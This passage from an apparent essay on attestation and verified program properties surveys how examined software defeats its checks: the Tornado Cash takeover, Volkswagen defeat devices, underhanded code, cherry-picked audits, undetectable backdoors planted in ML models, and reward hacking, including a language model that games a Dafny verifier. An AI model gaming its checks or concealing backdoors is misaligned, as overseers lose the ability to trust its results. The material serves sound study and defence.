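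The buyer could insist on a much narrower input, such as a strategy file that may contain only two numbers: the opening offer as a percentage of the van's estimated value, and the amount by which each later offer rises. A checker could then prove a property for every permitted pair, and the vendor could keep its chosen pair private. The opening offer could no longer depend on the reserve price. But a two-number strategy can't respond to much, so an honest vendor's program would probably bargain less well.

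#### Measuring the later input as well

The other remedy is to extend the measurement to whatever arrives later. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes comparing an agent's model, its tools and a digest of its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) with approved versions before the agent runs. So far this is a simulation without signed hardware reports, and it compares them only once, when a request first enters the system.

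*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) covers what happens after the check for skills, which are packages that add abilities to an agent. Once the agent has loaded a skill, it can't be changed for the rest of the session. Any attempt to modify it is logged and sent to a human operator, and an approved change produces a new skill that needs verification before the next session.

Measuring the later input keeps it fixed but doesn't make it safe. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that attested tools can have flaws that predate their signing. Individually harmless tools can also be harmful together, for instance if an agent combines several approved ones to send private data out. The buyer would learn little from the digest of a private strategy file, so she would need an audit of the file and the bargaining program together.

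### Code that changes after approval

If the vendor can replace the program itself, the examined version can be entirely honest about how it bargains.

#### The Tornado Cash takeover

Tornado Cash is a service on the Ethereum blockchain that makes cryptocurrency payments harder to trace. Holders of its token, TORN, vote on proposals to change the service. Each proposal is a program at a stated address on the blockchain. If the proposal wins, the governance program runs whatever code is at that address, with permission to rewrite the governance records.

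In May 2023, an attacker submitted a proposal to penalise some of Tornado Cash's operators for cheating. According to *tornado cash goveranance takeover* (0xvj, 2023), the attacker claimed that it was the same as a proposal the voters had already accepted, but it contained an extra function, "emergencyStop", that could delete the proposal.

*TornadoCash Governance Takeover*, a technical analysis that includes a working reproduction, describes how the attacker deleted the proposal after the vote and put a different program at the same address. This was possible because Ethereum could derive a program's address from its creator's address and a counter, without using the code, and deleting the creator reset the counter. The governance program then ran the replacement, which credited 10,000 locked tokens to each of 100 accounts the attacker controlled. These million tokens gave the attacker control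 of the governance system. Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* notes that the code that ran was not what the token holders had voted for.

The technical analysis lists a loss of $2.7 million, while Fortune's *hacker drained 1 million dollars from tornado cash governance system* (2023) reports that the governance system lost more than $1 million. Within a week, the attacker proposed handing control back, and the proposal passed by an overwhelming majority.

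There had been warning signs. Rekt's *Tornado Cash Governance* reports that people had noticed someone creating many accounts with no tokens, but dismissed it as a failed attack when nothing happened. The proposal that voters approved also contained the deletion function. OpenZeppelin (2023), a security firm, advises reviewers to watch for self-deletion in harmless-looking proposals, particularly those created by another program. But a voter who looked only for harmful actions in the proposal would have found none, because the attacker hadn't yet put the harmful program there.

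The technical analysis recommends that governance programs check that the code they are about to run is the code people voted on. The voters had in effect approved an address, and the code at an address can change. Imamura's protocol avoids this mistake because its build certificate identifies the binary by its measurement.

#### Time of check and time of use

Even a measurement describes a program only as it was when the hardware computed the measurement. The program can change between then (the time of check) and when somebody relies on it (the time of use).

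An attacker can record a good measurement, change the program, and then send the old measurement again. *Remote Attestation* (2021) describes the usual countermeasure, a nonce, which is a fresh random number that the verifier sends with each request. The device must include the nonce in its calculation, so an old answer no longer works.

A nonce proves that the measurement is recent, but not that the program was the same an hour earlier. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) considers electricity sensors that a utility checks once a day or once per billing period. An attacker can install software that reports false readings and restore the original program just before the check. The attacker doesn't need to know the schedule, because the attacker's software can erase itself when a request for attestation arrives.

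TEEs give better protection against such a swap. The buyer's encrypted connection ends inside the measured program, so the vendor can't substitute another program without the connection's key. But if the measured program accepts updates or plug-ins, its behaviour can change while its measurement stays the same as at launch.

#### Repeated measurement

An obvious response is to measure more often. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon calculate what this would cost on a small device. To catch every temporary change, the time between measurements must be shorter than the fastest attack. Let $C_{\text{app}}$ be the number of processor cycles left for useful work between measurements, and $C_{\text{RA}}$ the number that each measurement takes. The share of the processor available for useful work is

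$$U = \frac{C_{\text{app}}}{C_{\text{app}} + C_{\text{RA}}}.$$

Measuring 4 kilobytes of program memory takes about 3.6 million cycles, or nearly half a second on a typical small processor. If the fastest attack needs a million cycles, then

$$U < \frac{1}{1 + 3.6} \approx 21.7\%.$$

The device would spend almost 80% of its time measuring itself. A real attack could be much faster, for example if it only had to switch something on, and the device would then have even less time for useful work. Choosing the intervals at random doesn't help, because the longest one must still be shorter than the attack.

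Their alternative, RATA, adds a small piece of hardware that records when program memory last changed. Software can't alter this record, and every attestation includes it. To confirm that the program has stayed the same since time $t_0$, the verifier checks the measurement and that the last change came before $t_0$. An attacker who restores the original program has to write to memory, which updates the record. A second version, for devices without a reliable clock, records the verifier's latest challenge instead of the time. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon formally verified both designs and found that they add little hardware.

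RATA detects a change but doesn't prevent it, so the buyer might not learn of a swap until the seller had her reserve price. It also covers only program memory, so a new strategy file in data memory would not change the record.

#### Immutable code

Making the code impossible to change closes this gap completely, but it also prevents repairs. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon reject permanently read-only memory for small devices because owners need to update the devices, often remotely. A negotiator that nobody could update would keep any fault researchers later found in it.

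The buyer can get most of the benefit by requiring the program to stay fixed during each negotiation and measuring it again before the next, much as *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* does for agents. The vendor can then repair the program between deals if it obtains new certificates. This prevents the vendor from replacing the program during a negotiation, but not from using flaws planted in it beforehand. The Jekyll app worked on the iPhone, where nobody could modify signed code, without changing any of that code.

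## Properties established by tests, audits and code review

A proof about the negotiator would cover every possible run. Many attested properties rest on weaker evidence, namely that someone ran the program a limited number of times, or read its code, and found nothing wrong. A vendor can get a harmful program past even an honest examiner. The program can behave well only during the test, the code can mislead its readers, or the vendor can repeat the examination and show only the good results.

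### Programs that recognise the test

A new car model has to pass an emissions test before its maker can sell it. The tester puts the car on rollers and drives it through a fixed sequence of speeds. One American sequence, which imitates city traffic, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. Regulators publish the conditions so that independent laboratories can run the test fairly, but this means manufacturers also know exactly what a test looks like.

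In September 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of exploiting this knowledge. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), analysed the software in the engine computer, which Bosch had made. A function with the misleading name "acoustic condition" decided between a low-emission mode and a road mode:

1. When the engine started, the software checked that the coolant, fuel and oil were between −50 and 140 °C and that the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals. Almost any start meets these conditions. The engine then ran in low-emission mode.
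2. In versions from 2007 onwards, the software compared the distance driven with up to seven pairs of curves. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distance that a car could have covered by that moment in a particular test.
3. Once the car had strayed outside every pair of curves, the software switched to road mode.

Write $d(t)$ for the distance driven by time $t$, and $l_i(t)$ and $u_i(t)$ for the limits in the $i$-th pair. The condition for the switch was

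$$\forall i\;\exists t:\;\; d(t) < l_i(t)\;\text{ or }\; d(t) > u_i(t).$$

The software kept the car in low-emission mode until it had ruled out every test it was programmed to recognize, because treating a test as ordinary driving could have exposed the higher emissions. Treating ordinary driving as a test only made the car run cleanly for longer.

In road mode, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Low-emission mode fed more exhaust gas back into the engine, which reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, using this mode in normal driving would have worn out the soot filter after 50,000 miles, short of the required 120,000.

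The test results were true because the cars did meet the limit on the rollers. American regulators had already stated their purpose in rules prohibiting devices that weaken emission controls in normal driving, but the test could not check compliance with those rules.

Contag and colleagues found potential emissions defeat devices in 406 of the 926 software versions they examined. In 247 of them, they confirmed that the device changed the settings for recirculating exhaust gas. Their tool looked only for devices that recognize a test by its curve of distance over time, so it would have missed the simpler one they found by hand in the Fiat 500X. That car cleaned its nitrogen oxide trap less often from 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. They obtained some of the technical documents from car-tuning enthusiasts and couldn't be certain that these were authentic, although key parts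 matched the code.

Bosch wrote the code, and the car makers supplied the constants, including the curves. In some 2013 versions for a Volkswagen pickup, the constants switched the device off. An audit of the code without the constants would therefore have been as incomplete as an audit of the negotiator without its strategy file.

#### Tests the vendor can't predict

An auditor could test the negotiator against 500 simulated sellers. If the public audit configuration shows that they all reply within a second, the vendor can write:

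```
opening_offer(estimate, reserve)
    if every reply so far took under a second: return 0.8 * estimate
    else: return 0.8 * reserve
```

The obvious remedy is to vary the test conditions. *VW defeat devices*, by the ICCT, a clean-transport research group, also summarises a white paper with a seven-step method for detecting such software by testing the vehicle. The negotiator's auditor could vary how quickly the sellers reply, and the buyer could run disguised trial negotiations with the deployed program.

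Unpredictable tests work best against a program that has to misbehave often. Volkswagen benefited from road mode only if its customers' cars used it most of the time, so a drive on an ordinary road could reveal the difference. The van's vendor needs only one friendly seller. If one seller in 10,000 triggers the harmful behaviour, there is about a 95% chance that 500 random trials will all miss it. Volkswagen also refined its device to check the angle of the steering wheel, presumably because nobody steers a car on rollers. Four versions with this check were apparently released in December 2014, after Californian regulators had begun investigating.

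### Code written to be misread

A reviewer who reads the source code would notice a condition about reply times, so a dishonest author needs code that appears to do something else. The Underhanded C Contest invites programmers to write code that looks trustworthy but secretly does harm, and awards extra points if the author could pass off the flaw as an honest mistake.

In the 2015 contest's scenario, two countries had agreed to destroy nuclear warheads. Each wanted proof that the other was destroying real ones, but neither would show inspectors a warhead's radiation spectrum, because the spectrum would reveal secrets of its design. They settled on a program that compared the spectrum with a trusted reference and output only "yes" or "no". Entrants had to write a comparison that normally worked but would accept a fake under conditions the country being inspected could arrange.

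#### The winning warhead detector

Linus Åkesson won with a 66-line program, which he presents in *Faking Fissile Material* (2016). The program uses a standard comparison method and contains no suspicious calculation. The flaw is that the same type name means an 8-byte number in one file and a 4-byte number in another. Neither file contains both definitions, so nothing in either one looks wrong.

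When the first file passes a spectrum to the second, the comparison function reads each 8-byte number as two 4-byte numbers, so it reaches only the first half of the spectrum. It also misreads the values. A count of 10 becomes about 2.6 and a count of 1,000 becomes about 4.5, so a hundredfold difference shrinks to less than twofold. A fake with very little plutonium can then match the reference if something else in it radiates in the half that the function doesn't read. The extra radiation is needed because the program first checks, correctly, that the total isn't suspiciously low.

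According to *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016), about a third of the more than 40 entries used a different trick. They relied on an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero, which produces a special value called "not a number". Checking whether this value is below a threshold always gives false, so a program that answers "no" for scores below the threshold and "yes" otherwise will answer "yes". Most of these entries scored poorly, partly because experienced C programmers are suspicious of any division without a check for zero.

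The contest doesn't show how often reviewers would miss such flaws in practice, and its judges knew that every entry contained one. Some defences are also simple. A language that checks types across files, such as Java or Rust, would reject Åkesson's mismatch, and a test that changed only the second half of the spectrum would expose it. But the contest's sponsor, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, acknowledged in *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* that there were no standards for writing or reviewing such code in real arms control.

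#### Contracts that trap their readers

Code written to be misread has also cost people money. On the Ethereum blockchain, a program called a smart contract can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out under rules that anyone can inspect. Torres, Steichen and State studied honeypots, which are contracts that seem to contain an exploitable mistake, in *The Art of The Scam* (2019). When a reader sends money to exploit the mistake, the exploit fails and the contract's creator takes the money.

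One type of honeypot works like this:

```
multiply(payment)
    if payment >= balance: send back balance + payment
```

A contract holding 5 ether, Ethereum's currency, seems to return 10 to anyone who sends 5. But Ethereum adds the payment to the balance before the code runs. If the balance was $b$ and the payment is $v$, the real condition is

$$v \ge b + v,$$

which is true only if $b$ is zero. The rule about paying out is therefore another condition that never applies, like the negotiator's `verified` check. Other honeypots use two variables with the same name, which readers take to be one, or exploit gaps in what a popular website displays about a contract.

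Torres and colleagues collected 2,019,434 contracts, of which 151,935 were distinct. Their detection tool flagged 460 distinct contracts, with 690 copies in all. Source code was available for 323 of the 460, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 282 of those (87%) were honeypots. About 37% of the confirmed honeypots had caught at least one victim. Together they had 240 victims and earned their creators $90,118, or about $375 per victim.

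These figures are a lower bound on the number of honeypots, since the tool detects only eight techniques. They don't measure how well professional auditors perform, since many victims were probably amateurs and 63% of the confirmed traps had caught nobody. Still, some victims had read the code closely enough to find the bait. Torres and colleagues suggest that the apparent flaw holds the reader's attention, so the second one goes unnoticed. A vendor could use the same tactic by leaving a minor fault for an auditor to find and correct.

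Warnings helped but did not always work. Users had commented on 87 of the 282 honeypots on the website, mostly to warn others, but four of these contracts trapped their victims after a comment had appeared.

### Choosing which audits to show

Some examinations involve chance. A fuzzer tries random inputs, for example, and an AI code reviewer may give different answers to the same question. A vendor can therefore repeat the audit until the program passes and then, as Imamura warns, show only the passing result.

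Suppose a harmful program has a 5% chance of passing each audit, independently of the others. The chance that it passes at least one of $n$ audits is

$$1 - 0.95^n.$$

With 50 audits, the vendor has a 92% chance of passing at least once. A pass takes 20 audits on average, so if each audit costs £10, a certificate costs about £200. A single dishonest van deal brings in £1,000.

The table applies this to the earlier market, where 10% of vendors are malicious and an honest program passes a single audit 95% of the time. It assumes that every vendor runs the same number of audits and shows one pass if it has any.

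| Audits each vendor runs | Chance that a harmful program gets a pass | Chance of malice after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 40% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 64% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 92% | 9.3% |
| 100 | 99% | 9.9% |

A pass is strong evidence that the vendor is honest if there was only one audit, but almost no evidence if it came after 50 hidden audits, and the certificate doesn't show how many there were.

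#### Prescribing the audit

Imamura advises relying parties to prescribe the audit configuration instead of accepting whatever the developer presents. Otherwise the developer could try ten tools with five time limits each and obtain 50 different audits, even if none of the tools behaves randomly. If the relying party prescribes one configuration for a tool that always gives the same answer, the developer gains nothing by repeating the audit.

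For a fuzzer, the buyer also has to control the seed, the number from which the tool generates its random inputs. She can do this by choosing the seed after the vendor has committed to a digest of the program. If the seed were calculated from the digest, the vendor could change a comment in the source to get a new digest, and repeat this until the program passed. The buyer can also order several audits with fresh seeds. A harmful program with a 5% pass rate would pass three in a row once in 8,000 attempts, while an honest program would do so 86% of the time.

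#### Logging every run

Another remedy is a public log from which nobody can delete entries. If the vendor has run 50 audits, the buyer would expect about 47 or 48 passes for an honest program and two or three for a harmful one. Imamura suggests publishing certificates in such a log, which Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues had proposed for claims about software. But the log would be incomplete if the vendor decided which certificates to submit. The auditor would have to record each run before it starts, and the buyer would have to count a run with no result as a failure. Otherwise the vendor could disconnect the machine whenever an audit was going badly.

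The log also has to group runs by vendor or product, because each small change to a program gives it a new digest. Even then, a vendor could start again under a new company name. Honest developers can object that the log gives them an unfair record, because they fail many audits while fixing their programs. They could avoid this by doing their early tests elsewhere and logging only audits of a finished version.

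Dishonest vendors can also test their programs elsewhere before submitting them. Logging therefore stops them from relying on luck, but they can still rewrite a harmful program until it passes as often as an honest one.

### Property cards for machine-learning models

Developers of machine-learning models often publish a model card, a short document that reports details such as the model's accuracy and the make-up of its training data. Readers usually have to trust the developer. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* describes two systems that replace this trust with TEE reports. Laminator uses SGX and handles small classifiers. PAL\*M handles language models, using TDX and a graphics processor with its own TEE.

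| Attestation | What it certifies |
|---|---|
| Attribute distribution | This dataset has this make-up |
| Training | This model came from this dataset, architecture and configuration |
| Evaluation | This model got this score on this test set |
| Inference | This response came from this model for this query |

Each statement is precise, but a dishonest developer can satisfy it without serving its purpose. The evaluation certificate covers one test set, so the developer can train the model on that set, or try 50 sets and report only the best score. A dataset can contain equal numbers of men and women but have careless labels for the women. The verifier therefore has to choose the test set, keep its contents secret until the developer has committed to a model, and decide what other requirements the data must meet.

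The dataset with the certified make-up may not be the one the model learned from, because developers usually clean and convert a dataset before training. PAL\*M adds a certificate for this conversion, and another that links two kinds of digest of the same data. It also computes a digest of the records as the training program reads them from disk, because someone could otherwise alter the dataset after the hardware had measured it.

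In Laminator, the measurements added at most about 2% to the time needed to certify a dataset, train a model or evaluate it. In PAL\*M, certifying the make-up of a dataset read from disk took 68% longer, but the developer needs to do this only once per dataset. Training took up to 5.7% longer.

#### Training data that nobody may see

In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2024) tried to certify the make-up of private training data without a TEE. They require the method to work even if the developer misbehaves. In the more efficient of their two basic methods, the verifier trains many models, some on data with the required property and some on data without it. She then trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their first-layer parameters, and applies it to the developer's model.

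This method makes mistakes, so it is combined with a slower cryptographic method that checks the data and repeats the training without revealing the data. The verifier can set the faster test to wrongly accept only 5% of models, and let rejected developers appeal using the cryptographic method. Or she can set it to wrongly reject only 5%, and use the cryptographic method to spot-check random developers who passed.

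The 5% rate of wrong acceptances applies only to a single attempt. If a developer can submit 50 models trained on unsuitable data, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is again 92%. Spot-checks don't have this weakness if the verifier chooses them after the developer has committed to a model. With 20 checks among 100 accepted developers, each dishonest developer has a 20% chance of being caught, and whether that deters cheating depends on the penalty.

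### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these examinations depend on a bad model differing from a good one in a way that an examiner could find with enough effort. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that this assumption can be false in practice. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor and tell paying customers how to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

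Let $h$ be an honestly trained model that outputs 1 or −1, and let $\tilde h$ be a model with a backdoor. Anyone who has the secret key can turn any input $x$ into a very similar input $x'$ such that $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test $D$, the difference

$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)\text{ accepts}] - \Pr[D(h)\text{ accepts}]\big|$$

is negligible. Here an efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. In the earlier notation, the pass rates $q$ and $h$ are then practically equal, so a pass tells the bank nothing about whether the company is honest.

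#### When the examiner can only ask questions

The first theorem is about black-box tests, in which the examiner can submit inputs and see outputs but can't look inside the model. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered model treats part of each input as a signature on the rest, and reverses its answer if the signature is valid.

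This works for any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. No efficient examiner can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The van's vendor could use the same method to make the negotiator open at 80% of the reserve price only when a seller's message contains a valid signature. Unlike Volkswagen's software, such a program would behave well in any test that someone without the key could devise.

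An auditor who read the code could see the signature check, however, and Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide it.

#### When the examiner can see everything

The second theorem covers white-box tests. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, the examiner then has every parameter of the model and the training data as well. The theorem applies to a method called random Fourier features, which produces a model of the form

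$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right).$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ and the numbers $b_i$ at random, then learns the weights $w_i$ from the data. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret key $k$ and draws vectors that look random but satisfy

$$\langle g_i, k\rangle \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \pmod 1.$$

Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn and reverses its sign, so the sum and the answer also change sign. The trainer needs to falsify only the random numbers, and can use the correct data and follow the rest of the method exactly.

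Telling these vectors from honest ones is at least as hard as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which are regular grids of points. Cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can do this, and they base encryption on that assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another simple type of network, under a different assumption.

This result also limits what an auditor can certify. Suppose an efficient checker accepted only robust models, meaning those for which no small change to an input could reverse the answer. It would have to reject every model with a backdoor. But it can't distinguish these from honest models, so it would also reject nearly all honest models, even if every one of them was robust.

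#### What has followed since

The white-box theorem covers only models with one hidden layer, and it assumes the examiner sees them before anyone trains them further. The backdoor is also easy to copy, because someone who sees an original input and its altered version can subtract one from the other to get the key.

Later work has weakened the first limit. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box backdoors to a class of neural networks and language models in 2024. Their method uses cryptographic code-scrambling that is still far too slow for practical use. The 2026 paper studies a stronger kind of concealment in deep networks, in which the clean and backdoored models have almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help an examiner tell them apart.

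*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) studies multilayer classifiers that have already been trained. These are harder to handle, partly because their weights no longer follow a known random distribution that the altered weights can be compared with. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) distinguishes backdoors with a proof of concealment from those that have only evaded a selection of existing detectors and might be found by a better one.

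#### Preventing a backdoor without finding it

The bank could retrain the model a little to try to damage the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this can fail completely, because a dishonest trainer can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but doesn't change at all under the usual training method.

The bank could instead add random noise to several copies of each input and average the model's answers. This removes the effect of any change to the input much smaller than the noise. But a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, and too much noise makes the model useless for honest customers.

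Controlling the training is more promising. The white-box backdoor needs false random numbers, so the bank can supply genuine ones itself or have several independent parties generate them together. It then needs evidence that the company used them. Goldwasser and colleagues expected cryptographic proofs of training to take far more computation than the training itself, but the TEE certificates in Laminator and PAL\*M take much less than such proofs. A training certificate would block this backdoor if it also covered the source of the random numbers. It would not be enough if the bank had hired the company for its expertise, because the company would also choose the training method and could build a backdoor into that.

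## Specification gaming without intent to deceive

A program can satisfy a property while defeating the property's purpose even if nobody intended it to, unlike a backdoor that a company deliberately plants in a bank's model. Unintended cases can arise whenever an automatic search keeps any program that passes a check.

### Objectives met to the letter

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use that term for behaviour that meets an objective as written but misses the outcome its designer wanted. They had collected about 60 examples, many from reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results.

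Designers who wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block upside down. In a boat-racing game, the designers added a reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and the boat learned to circle, hitting the same blocks again and again. In a third case, people watched a robot hand through a camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it had grasped the object.

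A person who did that would be cheating. The robot hand needed no such intention, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward.

Searches of this kind have also produced several of the tricks available to a dishonest vendor. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs by changing them at random and breeding from the versions that pass the most tests. When researchers tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked only whether the output was in order, GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. The same program satisfies a newcomer's sorting specification. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score.

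The same paper describes programs that evolved to detect a test, much as Volkswagen's software did. A researcher named Ofria was studying small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. But the test always used the same inputs, and programs evolved that stopped copying whenever they received those inputs. When Ofria randomised the inputs, programs evolved that used their faster method only some of the time, which gave them a chance of passing the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent.

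Training can produce a covert channel. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the collected list, includes a system trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. The system encoded information in the maps in a form people couldn't see.

### Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people rely on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

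The regressional effect comes from noise. When the buyer tests many negotiating programs and picks the one that saves the most money, the savings reflect both skill and luck. If skill and luck are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, luck accounts on average for £200 of a program's £400 lead over the mean. The extremal effect arises when selection reaches cases unlike those in which the measure worked. The causal effect arises when the person using the measure changes what it depends on, as when a teacher raises grades without improving anyone's learning.

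The adversarial effect needs a second party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant give a simple model of one version, which they call Campbell's law. Let an audit score be

$$s = v + e,$$

where $v$ is the program's value to the buyer and $e$ is the audit's error. Let $w$ be the vendor's secret profit from the program, which can be negative. Before the audit, the vendor keeps programs for which the product $w \cdot e$ is large. Some of these are profitable programs that the audit overrates, and others are loss-making programs that it underrates. The audit then tends to reject the underrated ones, so those that remain are mostly profitable for the vendor and overrated. The buyer's own selection has completed the vendor's.

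In the cobra effect, the person using a measure creates the problem by attaching a reward to it. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. Training by reward is similar, since the boat pursued green blocks only because its designers rewarded it for them. A dishonest vendor's behavior is closer to Campbell's law, because the vendor wants something else from the start and uses the buyer's check to get it.

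### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a program's score on a substitute measure could make it worse at what its designer wanted. They call the substitute a proxy reward and the designer's real aim the true reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

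$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

If there is no such pair, they are unhackable, and a higher proxy reward never means a lower true one.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards the robot only for the attic.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
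|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The first policy scores higher on the proxy, but the owner prefers the second, so the pair is hackable. If the owner rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the problem disappears, provided the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. This is because the proxy then omits only the kitchen, and one room can never outweigh a difference in the other two.

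That safety disappears if the robot may act at random. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the worse policy again scores higher on the proxy.

#### The theorem and its assumption

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Suppose a set of policies contains an open set, meaning a region where any small enough change to a policy's action probabilities gives another policy in the region. Then any two rewards that are unhackable on the full set must rank all its policies identically, unless one of the rewards scores every policy equally.

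The reason is that the total reward is a weighted sum,

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, again with later occasions counting for less. For the robot, the sum is just each room's reward multiplied by the probability of cleaning it. Start with a policy that cleans every room half the time. Raise the attic's probability by 0.1 and lower the kitchen's by 0.2. The proxy reward rises by 0.1 and the true reward falls by 0.1. Such a change exists whenever the two sets of weights point in different directions, and an open set always leaves room to make it.

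The theorem still holds if we consider only policies within any fixed distance of the best possible score, or only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets contain open sets. But it doesn't apply to finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a finite set contains at least two policies that behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without giving them all the same score. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a set of two policies, a trusted reference policy and the best policy under a corrected proxy, and proves that the corrected proxy is unhackable on that pair.

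#### How much the theorem covers

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that Skalse and colleagues' definition is too restrictive, because it accepts only proxies that are equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues partly agree. Their definition counts a proxy as hackable even if it undervalues only policies that training would never find, such as one that has a dishwashing robot solve climate change. They also stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked.

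The result needs care when applied to attested properties. Programs up to a given length form a finite set, so the theorem doesn't rule out a good property for them. A property also gives only two scores: 1 for the programs in $L$, which have the property, and 0 for the rest. If the true reward is likewise 1 for the programs in $G$, which serve the purpose, the definition says that the pair is hackable exactly when

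$$L \setminus G \neq \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad G \setminus L \neq \varnothing.$$

The requirement "ensures true" is therefore unhackable. It accepts every program, so $G \setminus L$ is empty, and switching from a program that fails to one that passes can't make things worse, because none fail. But it doesn't protect the buyer, who needs $L \setminus G$ to be empty, whether or not the property also excludes some good programs.

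### Rewarding a model for verified programs

A proof checker gives a definite answer and is much harder to fool than a person watching a camera, so it looks like an ideal source of reward. Tan (2026) tested this in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* by training a seven-billion-parameter language model to write Dafny programs. Each task gave the model an English description, a formal specification and an empty function to fill in.

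A program earned 1 point if Dafny verified it and 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification. It earned nothing if the model had altered the specification or used a command that disables the checker. Over about 200,000 calls to the verifier, the average reward on tasks held back from training rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Partial credit explains little of this rise, because even if every program that failed verification had earned 0.1, at least 53% of the programs must have passed at the peak.

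Tan then read the model's answers to five of these tasks, which the training system had saved at each checkpoint. One task had a specification like this:

```
solve(n, k, L)
    ensures: the result is not negative
    return 0
```

The last line is the model's entire solution. It is unrelated to the problem in the description, but the proof is valid. In another task, the specification contained a helper function with the formula for the remaining area of a farm, $ab - a - b + 1$, and required the result to equal the helper's output. The model called the helper and received full reward.

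A customer who wanted the area of a farm would be satisfied with the second program, since it gives the right answer. It defeats only Tan's purpose, which was to train a model that can work out algorithms. The program that returns 0 would not satisfy any customer. Whether a program lies outside $G$ thus depends on whose purpose $G$ represents.

Tan defines a "hack rate" as the share of verified programs that changed the specification or disabled the checker. A program that returns 0 does neither, so it would count as a strict success under this measure. Five tasks are also too few to show how much of the 0.581 came from gaming.

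Tan next filtered the tasks, using another language model to rate their difficulty, how faithfully their specifications matched the descriptions, and how much of the solution they gave away. This left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. On the filtered tasks, the reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of training. The drop can't be attributed entirely to less gaming, because the filter also removed easy tasks and the new set drew on more sources. A larger model that could read the verifier's error messages and try up to four times did better, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1% during training.

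#### Cheating that a validator can block

The tasks came from a collection that Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) present in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*. Vericoding is their word for having a language model write a program and its proof from a formal specification. The collection has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and the researchers tested how well existing models could meet them. They looked for four kinds of cheating:

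| Method | Response |
|---|---|
| Disable the checker with a command such as "assume false" | Reject the solution |
| Replace a requirement with "ensures true" | Prevent the model from editing the specification |
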